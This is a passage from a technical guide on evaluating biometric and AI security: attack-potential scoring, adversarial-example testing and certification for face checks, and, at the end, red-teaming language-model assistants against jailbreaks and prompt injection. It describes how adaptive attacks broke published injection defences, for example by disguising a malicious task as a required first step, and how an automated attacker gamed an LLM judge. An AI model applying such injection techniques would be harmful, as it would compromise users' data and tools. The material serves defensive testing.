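An attack has two phases. In the discovery phase, the testers develop the attack and get past the system once. In the exploitation phase, they reproduce it at least once under operational conditions, using the knowledge and tools from the discovery phase. If both phases succeed, the testers have found a vulnerability and must score it.

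Each phase gets points for seven criteria, and more points mean a more demanding attack. The table applies the draft's points to three imaginary attacks, listing the points for discovery first and exploitation second.

| Criterion | Easy attack | Skilled attack | Skilled attack with custom-made equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 + 3 | 6 + 3 | 6 + 3 |
| Expertise | 2 + 0 | 5 + 2 | 5 + 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 + 0 | 2 + 0 | 2 + 0 |
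| Equipment | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 4 + 6 |
| Access to the product | 0 + 0 | 2 + 2 | 2 + 2 |
| Access to the victim's biometrics | 0 + 0 | 4 + 4 | 4 + 4 |
| Scrutiny during the attack | 0 + 0 | 2 + 3 | 2 + 3 |
| **Total** | **5 + 3 = 8** | **21 + 14 = 35** | **25 + 20 = 45** |
| Rating | No rating | Moderate/Substantial | High |
| Result at Substantial | Fail | Fail | Pass, with residual risk |
| Result at High | Fail | Fail | Fail |

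In the easy attack, someone with moderate experience needs three to seven working days to find a way in. A layperson can then repeat it in less than a day with ordinary equipment and a photo from social media. The attack scores 8 points in total, below the 10 at which ratings begin. It therefore gets "No rating", which means that it is too easy to rate and that a product it defeats fails.

The skilled attack takes an expert between one and five working weeks to discover, using information that the supplier shares only under a confidentiality agreement. Getting good enough recordings probably requires direct contact with the victim, and a trained operator is watching remotely. Repeating the attack takes less than a day and moderate expertise, but the attacker has to adapt it to unknown settings. The attack scores 35 points, which is within the Substantial band of 30 to 39, so the product fails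 at that level.

If the same attack also requires custom-made equipment, such as a hardware camera, its score rises by ten points to 45. That is above the Substantial level, so the laboratory passes the product and treats the attack as a residual risk. A buyer who sees only "Pass, Substantial" won't know that the attack succeeded.

The laboratory's judgement can decide the result in less extreme cases too. The draft has a category between standard and custom-made equipment, called specialised, for items that are fairly expensive or not sold in ordinary shops. That category is worth 2 + 4 points, which would raise the skilled attack from 35 to 41 and turn a fail into a pass. Two competent laboratories could easily disagree about whether a 3D camera is specialised. The report should therefore give the points for every criterion, with reasons, so that readers can check the borderline judgements.

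A laboratory can also exclude an attack by marking any criterion "not practical", for instance because a guard would be standing next to the attacker. The mark is for attacks that only powerful organisations such as intelligence agencies could carry out. The laboratory must explain the mark, because it excludes the attack regardless of its points on the other criteria.

Even the limits of the bands may differ in practice. Speaking from memory, David Yambay of iBeta said the High level covers attacks of up to 49 points, but the draft sets no upper limit. An attack that scored 52 would count as a failure under the draft but as a residual risk under Yambay's version.

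An attack's score also falls as the tools it needs become cheaper and easier to use. If the custom-made camera in the third example became an ordinary retail product, the attack would drop from 45 points to 35. The product would then fail an evaluation it had passed, even though its software hadn't changed. Readers need the original points to redo this calculation, so a certificate that gives only the level isn't enough.

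### A working attack or a success rate

The draft has no equivalent of APCER and does not require laboratories to calculate an attack success rate. Two successes are enough to establish a vulnerability, whether they came in two attempts or in 200. Hughes attributes the difference to the two professions on the committee. IT security specialists ask "did I get in or not?", while biometrics specialists estimate how likely an attack is to succeed.

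If only two of the imaginary bank's 400 injected deepfakes had succeeded in the earlier example, instead of nine, the rate would have been 0.5%, within the bank's limit of 1%. Under the draft, however, those two successes would count as discovering and reproducing an attack. The product would fail at Substantial unless the attack scored at least 40 points, which is unlikely for ten days' work with photos of social-media quality.

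The stricter rule makes sense for injection because software can repeat an injection many times, whereas someone with a silicone mask has to stand in front of a camera for every attempt. Experts from the European Association for Biometrics make the same point about scale. At a success rate of 0.5%, 10,000 automated applications would produce about 50 fraudulent accounts, so a low rate offers little protection unless something else limits the number of attempts.

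The result of a search for a working attack is good evidence for deciding whether to release a product or repair it. A fail is more informative than a pass, because it comes with an attack that testers can try again after the repair. A pass means only that these testers didn't find a sufficiently easy attack in the days they had. Carta describes the method as a "deterministic approach" to ensuring that a system has no vulnerability, but also warns that no system is invulnerable.

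Readers can also easily mistake a pass for an error rate of zero. *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* (Burt, 2026) reports such a pass. Even when a laboratory gives the number of failed attempts, as BixeLab did with its 48 on FaceTec's product, those attempts aren't a random sample of future attacks. Skilled testers change their approach after each failure, so the last attempt may be much more dangerous than the first.

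A pass also doesn't help much in choosing between two products that both passed. A more skilled laboratory may have tested one of them, or one may have passed despite a successful attack that scored 41. Biometric Update's *EUDI wallet onboarding can't wait for biometrics security standards completion* reports a similar complaint from government agencies that studied enrolment for the EU's digital identity wallet. They want CEN/TS 18099 to be more technically specific, and find that the wording of its current requirements leaves evaluators too much room for interpretation.

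Success rates are more useful for comparing products, or for checking whether a new version of a deepfake detector is better than the last. A laboratory can switch off the entry defences and feed the detector several hundred forged videos from each of several tools, along with genuine ones. The share of forged videos it misses gives some idea of how often they would succeed if an attacker got past those defences. But the rate applies only to those tools and becomes outdated as deepfakes improve. The proposed ISO/IEC standard *Information technology — Biometric deepfake attack detection — Testing and reporting* is intended to make such tests comparable.

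A supplier can sensibly search for working attacks on the whole product and also run a success-rate test on the detector. The results belong in separate tables, because averaging them together would hide any vulnerability the search found.

### What the evaluation report must contain

The draft prescribes an outline for the report. After the introduction, it requires:

- the identity of the product and its security target;
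- the security problem, the way customers use the product and its environment;
- the installation and ease of use;
- the design, including the documents supplied, the architecture and the places open to attack;
- the versions of the components used;
- the security functions that the laboratory analysed, those it did not, and the detailed test results;
- a summary of the findings, with an expert opinion on the product's security;
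- references.

Other clauses add facts that the report must include:

- whether the laboratory evaluated the injection detector or the full system;
- the numbers of instruments, injection methods, threats and attack types;
- how the testers made and prepared the instruments, the effort this took, how consistently they could do it, and any changes along the way;
- where the biometric data came from, and from how many sources;
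- the number of volunteers, with correct and incorrect decisions on honest presentations in total and for each person;
- what information the detector gives out, such as a score or a bare rejection.

The laboratory must also classify its findings using fixed terms. A vulnerability is a weakness that the testers turned into an attack and scored. A technical fact is a slight weakness or bad practice that didn't lead to an attack. A non-compliance is a departure from the security target. Under the draft, it does not call the product's security into question. Buyers should still read the technical facts and non-compliances, because an attacker with more time may be able to exploit a weakness that the testers couldn't exploit in 25 days.

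The list is long but omits the number of attempts for each attack type. A supplier should add it, even though it isn't a success rate, because "no success" after two attempts is much weaker evidence than after 100. Under the draft, the report is meant to be public, but the developer may keep it private. If the developer does so, a buyer should at least ask for the grid of attack types and the points of every successful attack, including those that the laboratory set aside as residual risks.

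## Testing a model with calculated changes to its input

An attacker who can inject an image into a face check controls every pixel value in it. The attacker can use an ordinary selfie instead of a deepfake, changing its pixel values slightly until the software matches it to the victim, although a person looking at it would still see the attacker. The bank's coverage table lists such adversarial examples as untested.

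A computer can calculate and try thousands of these changes overnight, without masks or volunteers. But mistakes in the calculation are common, and nearly all of them make the product look safer than it is. A good report therefore also needs evidence that the attacks worked properly.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

For a classifier, the tester looks for the change δ that increases the loss as much as possible within the budget ε:

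maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

As before, x is the input, y the right answer and f the model, while ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. A face-verification system has no fixed classes, so the tester uses the similarity to the victim instead of the loss:

maximise s(g(x + δ), t), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In this formula, g is the feature extractor, t the victim's stored template and s the similarity score. The attack succeeds once s reaches the match threshold. An attacker who wants to avoid recognition minimises the similarity to their own template. If the product also has an attack detector, the calculation should include the detector's score, because the altered image must get past the detector too.

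Testers mostly measure the size of a change in one of two ways. The L∞ size, used in the earlier example of a budget, is the largest change to any single value. The L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker changes three pixel values by 8, −8 and 0, the L∞ size is 8 and the L2 size is √(64 + 64 + 0), or about 11.3. An L∞ budget allows a small change to every value, while an L2 budget also allows a large change to a few values.

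Researchers usually scale pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so a budget of 8 grey levels is written as 8/255. Readers cannot interpret "ε = 0.5" unless the report also names the distance measure. An L∞ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn any picture into a plain grey rectangle. With an L2 budget of 0.5 and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, an attacker who spreads the change evenly can alter each colour value by just over two grey levels.

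The standard way to search for δ is projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient shows, for each pixel value, whether the loss rises or falls as the value increases, and how fast. In the L∞ version, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write each step as

new x = Proj(x + α · sign(gradient))

where α is the step size and Proj moves any value that has gone too far back to the edge of the budget. Suppose three pixel values start at 100, 150 and 200, the budget is 8 levels and the step size is 5.

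1. The gradient is positive, negative and positive, so the values become 105, 145 and 205.
2. At the new image, the gradient is positive, negative and negative. The values become 110, 140 and 200.
3. The first two values have now moved by 10 levels, so the projection moves them back to 108 and 142.

A real test repeats this a hundred times or more for every image, from several random starting points. For an L2 budget, the tester uses the relative sizes of the gradient's components as well as their signs, and scales the whole change down if it exceeds the budget. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a quicker version that takes a single large step. Carlini and colleagues warn against using it as the only test, because many defences stop it but fail against iterative attacks.

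### Attacks without the model's parameters

PGD needs the model's parameters, which outside attackers usually lack. They can instead calculate the change on a substitute model, as in an extraction trial. Such transfer attacks often work because models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to choose a substitute as close to the target as possible, such as the same model without its defence, or to calculate a change that works on several substitutes at once. A low success rate is weak evidence of robustness if the supplier tested only with a very different substitute.

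An attacker can also learn from the service's responses. If the service returns a score, the tester makes a small random change to the input, keeps the change if the score moves in the right direction, and repeats. If the service returns only "accepted" or "rejected", the tester can start from a picture that it accepts as the victim and gradually make it more like the attacker's selfie while keeping it accepted as the victim.

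In 2019, Carlini and colleagues considered it normal for such an attack to take more than 100,000 queries, though newer methods often need fewer than 1,000. The bank allows three attempts per application, so 1,000 queries would still take 334 applications. The retry limit is therefore a real defence, provided the bank notices when one person applies hundreds of times.

### Printed patterns and glasses

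Some attackers can't alter the image file but can change what the camera sees, for example with printed spectacle frames or a patterned sticker. The calculated pattern then has to still work after printing, in different lighting and when the head moves. To simulate this variation, testers calculate the gradient at every step for many randomly rotated, resized or darkened copies of the image and use the average to adjust the pattern.

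The budget also changes. The frames may look as odd as the attacker likes, so the budget usually limits the area that the pattern covers, and perhaps also the colours to those a printer can reproduce. A success rate from the simulation alone doesn't show whether the printed frames work, so the tester then prints the pattern and tries it in front of a real camera. The results belong in a table like the one for masks, with the number of prints, wearers and presentations.

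The same calculation works on sound because a voice recording is also a list of numbers. ASVspoof 5 includes adversarial attacks of this kind. If the attacker plays the recording through a loudspeaker or over a telephone line, the change must still work after playback or transmission has altered the sound.

### When the attack is at fault

Anyone can check an adversarial example once a tester finds it, but if the tester finds none, readers can't tell from a table of results whether none exists or the search was poor.

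*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes an image classifier whose class scores were so far apart that the computer rounded almost every gradient value to zero. PGD needs those gradients to find its changes, so the attack failed and the model looked robust. Croce and Hein then divided all the scores by a constant, which made the gradients usable without changing any of the model's decisions, and the attack started to work.

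*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how common this problem was. A defence with obfuscated gradients makes the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples, but the examples still exist. The defence may contain an operation such as rounding, which has no useful gradient, or change the image at random before classifying it. Very long chains of calculation can also make the gradient extremely small or extremely large.

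Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers claimed that these defences withstood attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The team broke six of these completely and one partially, while keeping changes to the input within the limits the designers had set. The attacks reduced the accuracy of four of the seven to 0%.

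If a defence cleans up an image before the model classifies it, the tester can run the cleaning step as usual but leave it out when calculating the gradient, because the cleaned image closely resembles the original. For a randomised defence, the tester averages the gradient over many random choices.

The two defences without obfuscated gradients used adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the right answers for the altered images. One was still 47% accurate on small colour pictures under attacks with a budget of about 8 grey levels. It was far from secure, but unlike the other results, this figure was probably close to the model's true accuracy under attack.

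Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks much more often. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all 13 defences they examined from leading conferences, although designers had already tested nearly all of them against attacks they considered adaptive. The designers had often reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than the designers' attacks, and usually stayed close to plain PGD with a better choice of what to maximise.

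The word "adaptive" in a test report is therefore not enough. The report should explain which weaknesses the testers suspected in this particular defence, what they changed to exploit them, and which attempts failed. The situation hasn't changed fundamentally since then. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness for systems that process both images and text. Adversarial training has held up best, but it reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs and doesn't protect well against kinds of change the developer didn't train for.

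### Warning signs in the results

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist based on experience with broken defences. They stress that a useless defence could pass every item and that some of the strongest defences fail at least one, so a supplier shouldn't present the completed checklist as a certificate. The most practical part of the checklist is a set of results that a working attack can't produce, similar to one that Athalye and colleagues had published a year earlier.

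| Result | Why something is wrong |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one | Many small steps should find at least what one large step finds |
| A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one | The white-box attacker can use the same methods and also knows the parameters |
| Random changes succeed where the gradient attack fails | A calculated search should beat chance |
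| A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate | The larger budget also allows every smaller change |
| The success rate stays below 100% with an unlimited budget | The attacker could replace the whole image |
| Twice as many steps still raise the success rate | The search stopped too early |

Suppose a supplier reports that impersonation attacks succeed in 12% of cases with a budget of 2 grey levels, 25% with 4, 38% with 8 and 41% with 16. With a budget of 255, the rate is still 41%. But 255 levels are enough to turn the attacker's selfie into the victim's photo, which the software should nearly always accept. The attack must be missing changes that would work, and it may have missed some at 4 levels too. Deleting the last figure from the report therefore wouldn't make the 25% reliable.

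Software can do some of this checking. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a test tool that recognised 11 of 12 set-ups with known gradient problems. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 64% to 100%, so a report of no problems from such a tool is helpful but not conclusive.

Testers should also try the attack on a model that they know to be weak. If it fails there, its failure against the product is not evidence that the product is robust. If a defence has several parts, testers can switch them off one at a time to find which one stops the attack. Sometimes it is a component that nobody intended as a defence.

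A report should combine the results of several attacks image by image. If attack A breaks 30 of 100 images and attack B breaks 25, with 15 in common, together they break 40. The model therefore withstands both attacks on 60 images, not the 70 that a reader might infer from a table of separate results. The difference can be large in practice. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares two attacks that are limited to changing a few pixels. Across its tests on one set of images, the stronger attack succeeded in 455 cases that the weaker one missed, but missed 263 in which the weaker one succeeded.

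### AutoAttack and the RobustBench ranking

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to be a test that doesn't depend on how well the tester tunes it. It runs four attacks in a fixed configuration. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that avoids the rounding problem. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The fourth doesn't use the gradient and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

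Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points. Even so, they proposed AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defences.

AutoAttack can still give different results from ordinary PGD. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for both attacks on the same 1,000 photos. One model kept an accuracy of 48.4% against PGD with 100 steps, and another kept 46.0%. Against AutoAttack, they kept 42.4% and 43.1% respectively, so the model that looked more robust under PGD was slightly less robust under AutoAttack.

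RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It accepts only certain kinds of models, because a fixed test can't give a reliable result for every defence. Its maintainers also welcome adaptive attacks from outsiders, especially where AutoAttack flags a result as suspicious.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the ranked models with ordinary ones in July 2026. The table lists the most robust model in each category. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photos in 1,000 classes.

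| Images | Budget | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy without attack | Best ordinary model, without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has risen well above the 47% of 2018, but the best model still misclassifies about a quarter of the pictures when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 levels. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so progress seems to have slowed, or at least moved elsewhere.

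The last two columns show that defended models are less accurate than ordinary ones, partly because the best ordinary models have more modern designs. When Bunzel compared each defended model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average loss was still between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points, depending on the category. A bank could reject many more honest customers because of such a loss, so a supplier should report its model's accuracy before and after adding the defence.

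RobustBench doesn't rank face or voice systems. A supplier that builds its face check on a highly ranked model has to retrain the model for faces and add a match threshold, so the published score doesn't apply to the finished system.

### AI agents that write adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs a different attack. AI agents have since begun to write them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 75 implementations of image defences, 51 from published research code and 24 from teaching exercises. An agent receives the code, the budget and 1,000 images, and must write a program that alters the images. It succeeds if the defended model's accuracy falls below half its normal level.

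Together, the agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. The best single agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the real defences. In an earlier version of *AutoAdvExBench*, a previous agent got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form, obtained a gradient for 22 and broke 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow software library. The agents failed on these because the code was old, so the failures are not evidence that the defences were robust.

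The attacks cost between about $0.50 and $4 per defence, so a supplier can hardly claim that an adaptive test is too expensive to try. The agents used models from 2025 or earlier, and current models are much better at programming. Agents have also improved attacks on language models. In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues report that their agents' attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

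A supplier should therefore run a current agent against its defence before it publishes a result, and state the agent's model, budget and instructions in the report. If the agent fails, a human expert should read its log, because the agent may have spent the whole run trying to install a library instead of attacking the defence.

### The 2025 face-recognition challenge

Most of this research concerns pictures of animals and vehicles. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the larger recent comparisons for faces, a challenge at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB). One track was for software that detects altered images, and the other was for face recognition that still works on them.

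The organisers used transfer attacks. They calculated the changes on ArcFace, a freely available face-recognition model, and tried them on the entries. Participants could train on images from ten attack methods. The final test used four methods, three of which weren't in the training data. Two of the four, PI-FGSM and SI-FGSM, follow the gradient. The other two simply damage the picture. One alters the most significant bits of its pixel values, and the other lays a grid of black lines over the face. From 11,000 clean image pairs and 100,000 pairs of different people, the organisers made 44,000 evasion attacks and 220,000 impersonation attacks.

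In the detection track, the winning entry, from the team BioLab, missed 0.19% of attacks and flagged 3.47% of clean images. A variant with a different threshold and training length missed 0.16% of attacks but flagged 16.98% of clean images. Another entry missed every attack and flagged no clean images.

The recognition track had a much wider range of results. The table shows the attack success rates for the winner, Team-Roma, and the better entry from the runner-up, Gradient Ascent.

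| Attack | Goal | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered bits | Evasion | 81.75% | 99.95% |
| Black grid | Evasion | 71.09% | 73.15% |
| PI-FGSM | Evasion | 40.63% | 27.57% |
| SI-FGSM | Evasion | 14.00% | 20.81% |
| PI-FGSM | Impersonation | 19.84% | 13.87% |
| SI-FGSM | Impersonation | 6.10% | 10.86% |

Team-Roma's overall success rate was 30.84%, but individual rates ranged from 6% to 82%, and as with masks, the attacker can choose the method. Evasion was easier than impersonation for both gradient methods. The grid and the altered bits leave visible damage that a border guard would notice but an automatic search through a photo collection might miss.

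The organisers didn't adapt their attacks to any entry, so the low impersonation figures apply only to attackers who don't know the defence. Team-Roma blurred each image slightly before recognition, but the organisers had calculated the attacks on a model without this blur. An attacker who knew about the blur could include it in the calculation, since blurring has a usable gradient, and would probably exceed the 6.10% success rate.

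One entry from another team came last, although it used adversarial training, the method that has held up best elsewhere. The defence couldn't make up for the software's poor face recognition, even on unaltered images. On those images, its equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally frequent) was 39.24%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What a proof adds

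Attacks can only show that a model is no more robust than a certain level. For some models, testers can also prove that it is no less robust than another level. The most practical method for large models is randomized smoothing, which works as follows:

1. The system makes many copies of the image and adds random noise to each. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ for every pixel value.
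2. The model classifies all the copies, and the most frequent answer becomes the system's answer.
3. The tester estimates p, the probability that the model gives this answer to a noisy copy.
4. If p is above one half, no change with an L2 size below R can alter the system's answer, where R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Its value at 0.9 is about 1.28, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. The proof works because a small change to the original shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so the model's answer stays the same for most of them.

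With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64 when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a change of this size, spread evenly, alters each value by only about 0.4 grey levels. An attack with the usual ImageNet budget of 4 grey levels per value can have an L2 size of about 6.1, nearly ten times the certified radius. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes the copies harder to recognise, which lowers p.

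The tester never knows p exactly and should use a cautious lower limit. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.87, which reduces the radius to 0.56. The report should state the number of copies and the confidence level.

The certificate applies only to the system with noise and voting. If the supplier certifies that system but leaves out the noise in the live service to save time, customers get a model without a certificate. The proof also shows only that the answer stays the same, so the answer may still be wrong. It does not cover masks, glasses or deepfakes, which change the picture far more than the radius allows.

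Carlini and colleagues also point out that, unlike a proof in cryptography, a proof of this kind applies only to a specific set of images, so it guarantees nothing about the next customer's selfie. With randomized smoothing, the service could calculate a new certificate for every selfie, but each certificate might take thousands of runs of the model.

A certificate is most useful next to an attack result for the same system and budget. If the tester can certify the right answer for 52% of test images and the best attack leaves 68% correct, the share that stays correct under any attack within the budget lies between the two, apart from a small statistical uncertainty in the certificates. If the gap is narrow, better attacks can't change the result much.

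ISO/IEC 24029 is the international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, from 2021, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs about a network's behaviour. A supplier that cites the series should say which part it used, which property it proved and for which inputs, because citing the series doesn't in itself imply any level of resistance.

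### Settings the report must disclose

Small differences in the settings can decide the result, so another tester needs enough detail to repeat the attack. In addition to the target of evaluation and the threat model, the report should state:

- whether the attack had to get past the whole product, including any image clean-up and the attack detector;
- how the testers chose the victims or target classes, and any substitute model they used;
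- the measure, the scale of the pixel values and the image size, with results for several budgets;
- each attack's loss, number of steps, step size and random starting points, and how the testers chose them;
- what the testers changed for this particular defence, how long they worked on it, and what failed;
- the number and source of the test images, the accuracy without attack, and the combined result of all attacks for each image;
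- the results of the checks for a faulty attack;
- for randomised defences, the number of repetitions, and for printed patterns, the prints, cameras and viewing conditions;
- for certificates, σ, the number of noisy copies, the confidence level and the radius;
- whether outsiders can get the code and the model.

The report must also define a successful attack. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right without an attack and 600 under attack. Its accuracy under attack is 60%. The attack success rate is 33% if it covers only the 900 images that the classifier originally got right, but 40% if it also includes the 100 that it originally got wrong.

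For the bank's face check, an entry with invented figures could read:

> Laboratory L tried to make server version 7.1 match the attacker's selfie to the victim's photo without triggering the attack detector. The testers had all model parameters and used 1,000 pairs of volunteers. They could change each pixel value by at most 4/255 (an L∞ budget) in images of 224 by 224 pixels. They ran PGD with 200 steps of 1/255 from ten random starting points, an attack with 5,000 queries per image, and an attack they developed for this detector in eight working days. At least one attack succeeded for 640 pairs, and the detector-specific attack succeeded for 610. Without any change to the images, the software wrongly matched one pair. Doubling the number of steps added three successes. With a budget of 64/255, the attacks succeeded for all 1,000 pairs.

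The 64% success rate applies to an attacker who has stolen the models. The bank should also ask for a separate result for an attacker who has only the app and three attempts per application. If the supplier gives only the second result, the bank won't know how much of its security depends on keeping the models secret.

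## Testing language-model services

The bank's coverage table can exclude prompt injection only while no language model reads what customers send. The bank will need a new kind of test if it adds an assistant that reads customers' messages and uploaded documents, looks up their accounts and sends replies.

An altered selfie has to stay within a distance ε of the original. Text has no useful equivalent of this limit, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a message, while rewording ten pages may leave it the same. The attacker can therefore write anything that serves the goal, but a test can limit the number of attempts, the computing time and the places where the attacker can put text.

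A jailbreak comes from the user, while a prompt injection usually comes from a third party and makes the user the victim. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write in *The Attacker Moves Second* that jailbreaks mostly produce content that endangers the public, while injections harm particular users, for example by leaking their data or deleting their files. The damage depends on the assistant's tools, so they are part of the target of evaluation.

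Some suppliers use "prompt injection" for two kinds of attack. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI calls an injection direct when users try to override higher-priority instructions, and indirect when the hostile text arrives through a tool. In OpenAI's August 2026 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. A supplier that pooled the two could report almost any figure in between by changing the proportion of each.

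### Deciding whether an attack worked

A face check either accepts the attacker or doesn't, but testers of a language model have to define a successful attack and then recognise one. This is easiest when the attacker wants an action, such as sending an email, because a program can check whether the assistant did it. Even then, the definition affects the reported success rate. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition in which an attack scored only if the assistant also completed the user's own task. In their main results, they counted every attack that achieved the attacker's goal, which gives higher rates.

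Jailbreaks are harder to judge because a refusal can still contain useful help. Anthropic gives an example in the September 2026 system card for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, published when the model is released.) A tester repeatedly asked for a list of invented political supporters. The model kept declining, but its refusals described how to put such a list together.

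Testers usually leave these judgements to another language model, which makes mistakes of its own. If T is the true success rate, and the judge recognises a share h of the successes and wrongly flags a share f of the failures, then

reported rate = h × T + f × (1 − T)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the judge recognises 40 of them but also flags 19 of the 950 failures. It reports 59 successes, or 5.9%, which is close to the true 5% only because the two errors partly cancel out. If just one attack had succeeded, the same judge would report about 21. A tester who has measured h and f on a hand-checked sample can correct the result:

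T = (reported rate − f) ÷ (h − f)

The sample should come from the attack run itself, because an automated attacker that learns from the judge's scores will also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In one experiment, Nasr and colleagues' attacker earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times, although this revealed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues call model-based judges potentially unreliable but give no error rate, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand. A supplier that relies on an automatic judge therefore has to measure the judge's error rate in its own test.

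### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences in October 2025. Each attack repeated a loop of proposing texts, scoring the system's responses, and keeping and improving the best texts. Some attacks used a language model to rewrite the texts, others used a model that learned to attack through reinforcement learning, and one used gradients. More than 500 people also took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

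| Type of defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds instructions, marks outside text or repeats the user's request | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: up to 98% |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: every case tested; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| Filtering | A separate model looks for hostile text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
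| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that hostile text should disturb | Data Sentinel: every case tested; MELON: 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's designers, for example, had reported 2% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted instructions. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching also looked strong against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, with rates as low as 1%.

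The Prompt Sandwiching defence repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model on that task. Attackers defeated it by presenting their own task as a step the assistant had to complete first, so that following the repeated request seemed to require the malicious step.

On a selected subset of scenarios, the search program succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. There were hundreds of participants, and a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded. Even so, the result weakens the case of a supplier whose evidence is that three employees tried for a week and found nothing.

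These results don't predict how often real attacks would succeed. For each test case, the reinforcement-learning attacker had 32 sessions of five attempts, and the researchers assumed ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken. They used different benchmarks for different defences, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't show that it is the best of the 12. The study does show that stopping a list of known attacks doesn't make a defence nearly unbreakable. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

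### Why fixed prompts understate the risk

A fixed test set contains attack texts that worked on some earlier system. Developers can train on them, deliberately or not, and the texts don't change when a model refuses. Anthropic's card lets readers compare results from a fixed set with those from a more flexible attacker on the same model.

The fixed set is a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Contestants in public competitions wrote the attacks, and Gray Swan chose those that worked on many models, which makes the set demanding. Even so, the success rate against Fable 5.1 after 15 attempts was 1.0% overall and 0.3% in coding scenarios. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, had trained on a different set of 40 coding scenarios and succeeded in 31 of them, with up to 200 attempts at each. Shade's extra attempts explain only part of the gap, since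 9.26% of its individual attempts succeeded.

The choice of test can reverse a ranking. On the fixed set, Fable 5.1 did better than Anthropic's Opus 5, with an attack success rate of 1.0% after 15 attempts, compared with 4.8%. Against Shade, Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5, on which 2.68% of attempts succeeded. Shade's figures may be too low for both models, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones. It had adapted to the scenarios but not to the models under test.

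Anthropic's comparison excludes models that competition participants attacked, because attacks written for a particular model tend to work better on it. This makes the comparison fairer, but none of the published figures measure attacks tailored to the model being tested, which someone attacking the bank's assistant would use.

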